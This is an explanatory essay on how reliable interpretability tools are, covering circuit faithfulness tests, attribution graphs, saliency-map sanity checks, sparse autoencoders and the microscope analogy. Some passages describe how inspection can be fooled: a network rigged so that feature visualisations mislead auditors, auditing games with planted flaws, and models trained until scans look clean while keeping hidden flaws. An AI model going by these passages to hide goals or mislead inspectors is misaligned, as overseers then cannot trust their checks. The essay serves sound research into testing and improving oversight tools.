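A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and derives its probabilities from these scores. On average, GPT-2 small scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one. Wang and colleagues then removed every head outside the circuit by replacing its activation with an average taken over sentences with three unrelated names. The gap between the two scores fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They use this comparison to measure the circuit's faithfulness.

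The circuit also led to a prediction that if the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the errors are hard to attribute to the longer text alone. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

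The circuit is less compact than it first appears. Wang and colleagues report that it makes up 1.1% of the model's heads, but they count each head once for every position in the sentence. Counting each head only once, the circuit contains 26 of 144 heads, or 18%. They also left all the blocks of neurons running, and when they removed every block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The diagram shows how information moves between words but omits the rest of the model, which the circuit relies on.

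The induction heads also show why naming a part is risky. Researchers already knew these heads from repeated sequences, where they raise the score of "B" if "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" comes up again. In the Mary and John circuit, they help to indicate where "John" first occurred. Someone who assumed that the heads always served their original function would have misread the circuit.

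Wang and colleagues also gave their diagram a harder test, which they call completeness. If the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do about the same damage. It did when they chose the heads at random or removed one group at a time. But when a program searched for the heads whose removal would make the two differ most, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original preference for the right name. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the diagram leaves out. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did worse than the full circuit on some of the completeness tests but came closer to the whole model's score, within 0.1, so a poor diagram can still get a good faithfulness score.

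### Parts that take over when others go

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, which seemed to produce the answer, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Eight backup heads had unexpectedly started doing more of the copying. The researchers guessed that this was due to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

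McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in a 7-billion-weight model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a person plays, and removed its attention layers one at a time. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when they remove the layer and let everything after it respond.

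For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that rely on it. A later attention layer often contributed more after the removal. Some late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less when that answer had less support. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss.

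The weights stayed the same throughout, so in that sense the wiring is fixed, but the parts doing the computation changed. A researcher who removes a part and sees little change may wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues think the more important components may even be the ones a model can best do without, which would make simple removal tests misleading in the cases people care about. Lesion tests can also mislead on a microprocessor, which is a literal circuit.

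Their findings also give circuits some support. Apart from the layer that compensated, the other attention layers barely reacted to a removal. If everything in the network depended strongly on everything else, more of them would have reacted.

### What counts as removing a part?

Researchers can't remove part of a neural network the way an electrician cuts a wire, because the part still has to output some number. They can set its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on a different input. They can change what it sends to every later part or only what it sends along one connection. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven well-known studies and finds that no two used the same method.

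Miller and colleagues then retested the Mary and John circuit with other reasonable methods. The original score was 87%, but some methods gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave "Mary" a larger lead over "John" than the whole model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit ranked "John" above "Mary". When they removed connections instead of whole heads and respected the word positions in the original diagram, the median score was well above 100%. They find this result particularly worrying because this test best matches what the diagram shows.

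A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the whole model scores "Mary" 4 points above the alternative in one sentence and 1 point above it in another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If we calculate the percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives much higher scores on their circuit. Scores for individual sentences also vary far more than the averages show, and a few reach tens of thousands of percent.

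Some of this disagreement is about what the task is. Every sentence in the test needs a name at the end. Replacing a head's activation with an average removes information about which name it should be but keeps the information that a name is due. Setting the activation to zero removes both. Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of replacing activations partly defines the task, so a set of sentences alone does not determine the best circuit. How the task is defined can also change how capable the model appears. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small scored "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy on the task at 79.7%. The first figure is probably higher because it compares only the two names and ignores every other word the model might produce.

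The ambiguity can remain even when researchers have the source code. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that a program had compiled from readable code. One of them computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. It uses a connection that carries information about position, which is the same for every text of a given length. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another text changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, but setting the activation to zero breaks the model. Three automated methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on such models. They made none once all three tested connections and the answer key used the same kind of removal as they did.

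### Thousands of diagrams for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a network has only one correct circuit diagram. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

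The researchers deleted different combinations of neurons and connections from one network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted all the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations of the same network, most of which contradict each other. They also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that behaves like it, even after interventions. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

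The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. With the first approach, no network had just one explanation. In a bigger network that the researchers trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

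These tasks are very easy, and XOR has only four cases, so a perfect score rules out few explanations. A richer task should rule out more, and there is some sign that it does. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. The counts show that a circuit can pass the usual tests without being the only one that does. They come from tasks too simple to show that a language model has thousands of equally good circuits for choosing "Mary", but nobody has shown that the problem goes away in large models.

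It is less clear how much this matters. The complete diagram of a network, with all its weights, is unique, but the same network can have several valid simplified diagrams. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that have different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Any diagram that predicts the effects of an edit may be enough for someone who wants to edit a model, but not for someone who wants to know which route the model took to an answer, since two valid diagrams could show different routes.

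### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates this with attribution graphs. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method.

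Haiku's neurons are mostly polysemantic, so the team does not use them as the parts of the circuit. It trains a second network to approximate the output of Haiku's blocks of neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. Substituting these features for the neurons gives a replacement model, which only approximates Haiku. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded any that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

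To study a single prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. They also record Haiku's attention patterns on that prompt and hold them fixed. The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as Haiku, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes make up any difference.

With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by the weight between them. If a "Dallas" feature had an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 on a "Texas" feature, the arrow between them would have a strength of 3. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the features and arrows that contribute most to the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. Hundreds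 of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. Researchers then look at texts that activate each feature, give it a label, and group similar features by hand.

In the finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and "capital" leads to "say a capital", and these paths join at "say Austin". A shortcut also bypasses "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues treat the diagram as a hypothesis about Haiku, because so far it describes only the replacement model.

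They tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any of these effects. These results are good evidence that Haiku represents the state as a step towards the answer, even if much of the rest of the diagram is wrong.

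Some checks are weaker evidence than others, because the technique for changing activations guarantees that some effects on early features will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and rely mostly on changes in the model's answers, which the technique does not guarantee. They chose their examples from cases where the method had worked.

Holding attention fixed is a more serious limitation. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their graphs include the information that moves from one word to another but not why the model moved it. In the Mary and John sentence, that is a large part of the explanation, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend. An attribution graph of the sentence could show "Mary" reaching the output but would not show why "John" didn't.

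### Where does a circuit end?

Researchers choose the pruning setting that determines where an attribution graph ends. Work on image classifiers suggests that circuits may often have no natural boundary. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a method that cuts away connections until only those needed for one category, such as a type of animal, remain. Half of the circuits needed no more than 5% of the network's connections to reach 85% of the full network's score, so the hope that a circuit has few parts holds up fairly well. But the circuits were not always separate. The overlap between those for different categories ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%.

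Pruning also improved many of the circuits. With about 13% of the connections left, the typical circuit's score was 188% of the full network's. The researchers suspect that pathways in the full network compete and inhibit each other, and that pruning removes this competition. If so, a circuit can outperform the network because it leaves out part of what the network does.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit that works would help. It seems arbitrary to reject a different explanation because it has one more node, and size did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They would rather have researchers show that the parts they leave out have no effect on the behaviour. The Mary and John circuit would have trouble meeting this standard because of the blocks of neurons it leaves running.

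In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026), Deng and Jin looked for groupings across a whole model instead of starting from one task. They applied measures from brain research to features in two small Google models, to see whether the features form communities as regions of the cortex do. In neuroscience, a connectome is a map of physical connections, but Deng and Jin's networks link features that are active at the same time. Features can be active together without being connected, so a community of this kind may not be a circuit.

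Researchers have also begun to use AI agents to search for circuits, and a published circuit could serve as the answer key for grading them. Miller and colleagues had already warned that the published answer depends on how researchers removed parts of the network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) raises another problem, which is that an agent that produces the right diagram may have remembered it from the literature instead of finding it in the network. As an example, the paper gives an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the Mary and John circuit. The answer names the main groups of heads and cites the published work, though it credits Anthropic when most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

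## Do tools for looking inside a network work like a microscope?

Every circuit diagram depends on the tools researchers used to find its parts, and many researchers compare those tools to microscopes. Olah and colleagues begin *Zoom In* with moments when "science zoomed in", as when microscopes revealed cells, and suggest that the study of neural networks may have reached a similar, though more modest, turning point. They end with Robert Hooke, whose *Micrographia* of 1665 contained drawings of what he saw through a microscope, including the first picture of a cell. By their account, the microscope had languished for about fifty years before that. They point out that the discovery of cells changed science even though it was a qualitative result, to encourage interpretability researchers who worried that nobody would take their pictures seriously.

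But Hooke saw cells without learning what they were. The essay also lists three claims that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, more than 170 years after Hooke's observation. Two have held up, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

### Microscopes, atlases and brain scans

In April 2020, a month after *Zoom In*, OpenAI put a collection of pictures called Microscope online. It covered every significant layer and neuron of nine image classifiers. Existing software could already make the pictures, but Microscope cut the time needed to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds, and OpenAI says this speed helped its researchers find unexpected features. Each neuron also had its own web link, so if someone claimed that a neuron detected cars by combining wheels and windows, readers could look at all three neurons. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches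 Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reports that the collection contains millions of images, and The Next Web (2020) likened using it to comparing cells under an actual microscope.

The phrase "microscope AI" turns the comparison around, so that the network is the instrument and the world is the specimen. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes the idea: people would train a network to predict some body of data, look inside to see what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves instead of letting an AI system act. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give people access to its linguistic knowledge instead of producing translations. Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with ones that act. In the comments under Hubinger's post, Olah credits Nick Cammarata with the term. Another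 commenter, Daniel Filan, objected that Go players had learned a lot from the moves of Go programs but, as far as he knew, nothing from their insides. In 2023, however, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program, and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that called for those concepts.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presented attribution graphs like the one for Dallas and Austin as the product of "a kind of AI microscope". Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making such graphs. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, prefers a medical comparison. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hopes for an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including any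 tendency to deceive. He bets strongly that the field will get there within five to ten years. He reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one model and guesses that even a small model contains a billion or more, which makes the remaining work sound like a matter of better resolution.

All of these comparisons suggest that the instrument shows what is there. Olah made the same point about telescopes in an earlier essay, which Hubinger quotes. He wrote that users stop noticing a good telescope, but a scratch on the lens is highly visible.

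The analogy is weakest here because a microscope magnifies things that are too small to see, while researchers can already see every number in a network. Interpretability tools compute something new from those numbers, and each step of the computation can add a pattern of its own. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes how to map the visual concepts in one layer. Researchers run a million images through the network and record one set of activations from each. A program squashes these onto a flat surface, with similar ones close together. The researchers then divide the surface into squares, average the activations in each square, and generate a picture for each average. An error in any of these steps might look like a real concept rather than an obvious flaw.

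### Saliency maps that ignored the network

A saliency map highlights the pixels of a picture that seem to have mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for an answer such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods process the gradient to get a cleaner map. If the map highlights the bird, that looks like good evidence that the network was using it.

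Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They took Inception v3, an image classifier, and replaced its trained weights with random ones in 17 steps, starting at the output end. By the last step the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that explained its answers should have changed completely. The plain gradient changed, but the maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation stayed the same throughout. With two other methods, a person could still make out the bird in the image after several steps, although the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels they marked as counting for or against the answer.

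They found something similar with a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation gave "virtually indistinguishable" maps for the trained network and one with completely random weights. A doctor would therefore have learned nothing about the trained network's reasoning from its map.

One cause is that some methods multiply the gradient by the picture itself. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value 0, so their product with the gradient is also 0 and the background stays blank. The digit shows up even if the gradients are random noise. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly similar to the maps from guided backpropagation.

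*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that the outcome of these tests depends on the task, so *Sanity Checks* doesn't prove that the methods always ignore the network. If a photograph contains one object, a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps of that object because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed from those for a network with random weights. So the method can respond to what a network has learned, but someone can't tell from an ordinary photograph and a convincing map whether it did.

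### A picture made to order

The images in OpenAI's Microscope come from feature visualisation, in which a program builds an image from noise to activate a chosen neuron. Olah and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link, since everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron more active. That is a fair point about the image, but it is less clear that the image also shows how the neuron responds to photographs.

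Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023) by rigging a network. Images that a program builds from noise look quite unlike photographs, and a network can tell the two apart. The researchers added units that detected artificial images and took over when one appeared. This let them make a neuron's visualisation show almost any picture they chose, while the neuron still responded to photographs as before. The maker of such a network could therefore mislead an auditor who relied on these visualisations.

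Most networks haven't been rigged in this way, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that an ordinary classifier processed visualisations and photographs along largely different paths through many of its layers. This is weaker evidence against visualisations than the rigged result, because an image can be processed along an unusual path and still show the feature a neuron detects. The case for curve detectors holds up fairly well because it doesn't rest on visualisations alone, but an interpretation of a neuron based only on its picture in Microscope is less secure.

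### Readable features in networks that had learned nothing

A more recent tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature. Because a list can have tens of thousands of directions, they usually have a language model read the texts that activate each one and write a description. They grade the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the direction will be active in new texts.

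Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this procedure much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights, which can't produce a sensible sentence. For each SAE, they graded descriptions of 100 randomly chosen entries. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models.

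The team also ran a control in which a word's vector was different random noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the readable features in the random networks are real but come from the text, not from anything the model learned. Normally a word enters the model as the same vector each time. Random layers scramble that vector in a consistent way, so an SAE can still find a direction for "Tuesday".

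Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they looked beyond the scores. In the random networks, most entries responded to one word or a handful at every depth, while in the trained networks, later layers had entries that responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. The SAEs apparently picked up some of what training had added, but the standard score couldn't detect it. Heap and colleagues also mention work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

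### What the dead salmon was for

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found spots in the fish that seemed to respond. The scanner divides the image into thousands of small blocks, and the program tests each one separately. If it tests 8,000 blocks, each with a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, it will flag an average of eight even if none of them respond. The spots disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests, so the error came from the statistics and not from the scanner.

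Méloux and colleagues' *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) produces the same effect in a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and, without a correction, found plenty of activity that correlated with positive or negative opinions. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations, and it distinguished good reviews from bad ones better than chance.

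They propose comparing the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. Suppose a probe does well on one layer of a trained network, and probes on 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well. The p-value, which measures how easily luck could explain the result, is (3 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 4%. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the p-value above zero, because no finite number of copies could justify a value of zero.

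They ran this test on three kinds of information:

| What the probe tries to read | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer does much better | No layer is clearly better |
| A word's part of speech (BERT) | Does better, most of all in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are clearly better |
| Where a place is on the globe (a small Pythia model) | Does far better, even before the first layer | The final layers are clearly better |

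BERT may still learn something about opinions, despite the result on film reviews. A review that contains "terrible" is easy to classify from its words alone, and random layers preserve a lot of information about words. The geographical result is more favourable to the probes. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, whereas the trained layers kept it above that level. The model seemed to learn some geography beyond what its word vectors contained, although someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the model with learning all of it.

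A standard correction removed the salmon's apparent brain activity, but Méloux and colleagues point out that such a correction can't show which explanation is right when several fit equally well, as many did for the XOR network. They show that a further experiment sometimes can. Suppose units A and B both copy an input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers who keep only A find that the network still works, and so do researchers who keep only B. Each team's explanation looks correct but leaves out half of the mechanism. They can resolve this by setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The output changes to 1, which a diagram containing only B can't explain.

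### How biologists came to see a structure that wasn't there

Real microscopes have shown false structures too. From the 1950s onwards, biologists who looked at bacteria with electron microscopes saw pouches where the cell's membrane folded inward. They named the pouch a mesosome and suggested functions for it, such as helping to build the cell wall or to separate copies of the DNA. To prepare the bacteria, the biologists hardened them with chemicals, removed the water, embedded them in plastic and cut them into thin slices. In the 1970s and early 1980s, other researchers froze living bacteria very quickly instead and found few mesosomes or none. Most biologists concluded that the chemicals had caused the folds.

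A sharper microscope would not have exposed the mistake, because it would have given a sharper picture of the mesosome. Many laboratories saw the same thing, but this was not independent confirmation, because they were preparing their bacteria in similar ways.

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in his 1981 essay "Do We See Through a Microscope?" and in *Representing and Intervening* two years later that people are right to believe in much of what microscopes show. One reason he gave is that they act on the specimen rather than only look at it. A biologist can push a fine glass needle into a cell, watch it go through the wall, inject some fluid and see the effect. His other reason was that instruments that work in different ways can show the same thing. Small dots called dense bodies appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope, and the same arrangement of dots appears under a fluorescence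 microscope, which relies on different physics. Hacking thought it would be a ridiculous coincidence if two unrelated processes produced the same false pattern.

To compare the two pictures, the biologists put the platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. Someone had drawn the grid large and then shrunk it photographically. Hacking pointed out that we know what is on the grid because we made it, so an instrument that shows the right letters has passed a test.

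Historians and philosophers disagree about whether biologists actually reason from agreement between methods. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that such agreement had not settled the mesosome question, because mesosomes turned up with more than one method and biologists disagreed about which methods to trust. Sylvia Culp replied that the methods with the most independent assumptions did agree, and that their results counted against the mesosome. The dispute suggests that showing two instruments are independent takes some work.

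### Which interpretability tools pass Hacking's test?

The microscope comparison fits guided backpropagation poorly. Its pictures of ordinary photographs stayed the same when the network's weights were replaced, which is about as drastic a change as possible. A microscope that showed a cell even when the slide was empty would have the same fault. The comparison fits the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 best. Olah and colleagues got the same answer from the neurons' activations and from the weights, which are separate sources of evidence, and they built a working copy of the detectors by hand.

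Interventions also provide good evidence for attribution graphs. In an example from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It ended the second line with "rabbit", and the graph indicated that it had chosen the word before it began the line. When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, so they weren't just finding what they expected. Anthropic still warns that some of the mechanisms in its graphs may be artefacts of the tools.

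*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared normal SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to random. On a test of how precisely researchers can edit a model's knowledge by changing SAE entries, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. If almost random directions are as good for editing as learned ones, a successful edit is poor evidence that the SAE has found the directions the model uses.

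"Almost random" could mislead, however, because in one handicapped version each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle apart, so a tilt of 37 degrees towards a real feature is a lot of learning. The results therefore give stronger support to Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the usual scores can't certify an SAE than to the claim that SAEs learn nothing. Like Hacking's needle, the edit shows that the tool reached something, but many other directions would have worked too.

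Two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same method don't provide independent evidence, just as two laboratories don't if they treat their bacteria with the same chemicals. To get such evidence, researchers would have to compare an SAE's features with the weights, or with behaviour that wasn't used to find those features.

Hacking's lettered grid may be the most useful of his ideas here, because researchers can make networks and data whose contents they already know. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally look respectable. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Someone who checked only how well the SAEs reproduced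 the activations could not have told which one recovered the most features. In an easier version where every feature was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

Interpretability tools can also be tested on whole models where the right answer is known. Hubinger describes an "auditing game" from 2019 in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for instance to make it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to find the change using only interpretability tools. Amodei reports a later version at Anthropic, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some of them making good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but one planted flaw and a handful of teams provide far less evidence than there is for medical scans, which have long been checked against what surgeons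 and pathologists find in the body, including how often the scans miss a disease.

The MRI comparison also fails for treatment. Repeated scans don't make a tumour look healthier, but if a company trains a model until its scan looks clean, the model may keep the same flaw in a form the scan can't detect. Amodei therefore advises companies to be very hesitant about training production models on the results of such scans, and not to consult the scans too often when deciding how to change the training.

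## What changes when a network is studied as an organism?

Engineers usually judge a machine by how well it works, while biologists make and test claims about what is inside a living thing. Olah and colleagues wanted interpretability researchers to work more like biologists, and they modelled their own claims on Theodor Schwann's claims about cells. Schwann held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is both an individual and a building block, and, mistakenly, that cells form like crystals. Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality.

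Olah and colleagues knew Schwann had been partly wrong, and thought it useful to state a claim strongly even if it might turn out to be false. Schwann's mistake about how new cells form did little lasting harm because other people could look for themselves. By the mid-1850s, Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow had argued that new cells come from the division of old ones. The claims about networks are harder to refute because Olah and colleagues offered them both as descriptions and as advice on how to think about networks. If experiments showed that features are not the basic units, someone could reply that it is still useful to treat them as if they were.

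### Borrowing a standard of evidence

Olah and colleagues thought interpretability resembled what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a field without a paradigm, in which researchers don't agree on what to study, how to study it or what counts as a good result. Researchers from machine learning wanted a benchmark, a standard test that scores each method, while those who studied how people use computers wanted to test explanations on users. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful, but a doctor might find a saliency map useful even if it had nothing to do with the network's reasoning. Olah and colleagues proposed instead to make claims about networks that experiments could disprove. This is very hard for a whole network, so they concentrated on small circuits and accepted that each result would cover little of the network's behaviour.

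The demand for statements that can be proved wrong comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Kuhn doubted that science works that way, arguing that scientists seldom drop a theory when one prediction fails because they can blame the instruments or the set-up. This is especially easy in a field without agreed methods. When the Mary and John circuit did badly on some tests and well on others, it was unclear whether the circuit or the tests were at fault. A failed prediction can refute a circuit only once researchers agree on how to test it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field's standards are still evolving and cites several recent papers that call for falsifiable and reproducible claims.

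### What a quarter of the prompts can prove

Lindsey and colleagues put "biology" in the title of their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compare features with cells but warn against taking this too literally, because a cell is well defined and a feature is not. They also compare training with evolution, since both are simple processes that produce complicated results.

The paper is mostly case studies, such as those about Dallas and the rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues think such qualitative work is the best way to judge a method, just as people judge a microscope by what it helps them discover. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper presents the successes, which they call existence proofs and a biased sample.

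The couplet is good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, and failed graphs for other prompts do not weaken it. One case is enough to show that something exists, just as a single platypus proves that some mammals lay eggs, however the zoologist found it. But if researchers ran interventions on many prompts and published only those that came out well, luck could explain the results. Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to choose their cases before running these experiments, although they did not register their predictions in advance.

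A case study can show that a mechanism exists without showing how common it is, just as the platypus shows that some mammals lay eggs but not how many do. Suppose researchers try 100 prompts, get a clear graph for 25 and find planning in 20 of those. The model may have planned on none of the other 75 prompts or on all of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 95%. The 80% rate among the 25 can't be assumed to hold for the rest, because those prompts are probably not typical. The method is likely to work best on mechanisms simple enough to draw. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They don't know whether Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to plan the others or their replacement model lacked the right features.

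Drawing conclusions is even harder when a tool finds nothing. If 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and a tool detects such a goal a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm, it will miss 150 of the 200 and find nothing in the other 800. Of the 950 models that look clean, 150, or about 16%, have a hidden goal, compared with 20% of all the models before testing. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly say that if their methods found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

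### How a network differs from an organism

Many of the differences between networks and organisms make networks easier to study. Researchers have complete access to a network and can repeat an experiment exactly, whereas a biologist cannot give the same mouse the same experience twice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability "the strange science" for this reason. Physicists observe something and look for mathematics that describes it, but interpretability researchers start with the complete mathematics and run experiments to find out what it means.

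Ayonrinde and Jaburi still consider interpretability a natural science, because its main aim is not to prove theorems. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit to explain what they could see. They want explanations that experiments could refute and that match a model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. They also argue that interpretability depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms networks use to handle new cases. This conjecture would be hard to refute, since a failure to understand a network might only mean that nobody had found the right method yet.

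Training differs from evolution in ways that make biology a less reliable guide to networks. Evolution works on populations in which some individuals leave more offspring than others, while a training program usually adjusts a single network, calculating which way to nudge each weight. Animals also share ancestors. Humans, bats and whales inherited the same arm bones from a common ancestor, so a biologist who has dissected one mammal knows roughly what to expect in the next. Two networks trained from separate random starting weights have no common ancestor, so any similar parts are more like the eyes of octopuses and humans, which evolved separately to meet similar demands.

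### Do separately trained networks share an anatomy?

Olah and colleagues asked readers to imagine a world in which every species had an unrelated anatomy. People there would probably study humans and a few domestic animals and ignore the rest. If networks were like that, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope those models stopped changing every year. If networks do share features, researchers could compile something like a periodic table and consult it for each new model. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described their evidence for shared features as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image classifiers.

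Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, point out that universality can mean several things:

| Kind of universality | What two networks have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Their outputs | Both predict the same next word |
| Algorithmic | The steps they take | Both sort a list by the same method |
| Representational | The information they hold | Both represent a word's position in the text |
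| Implementation | Individual parts | Both have a neuron for French |

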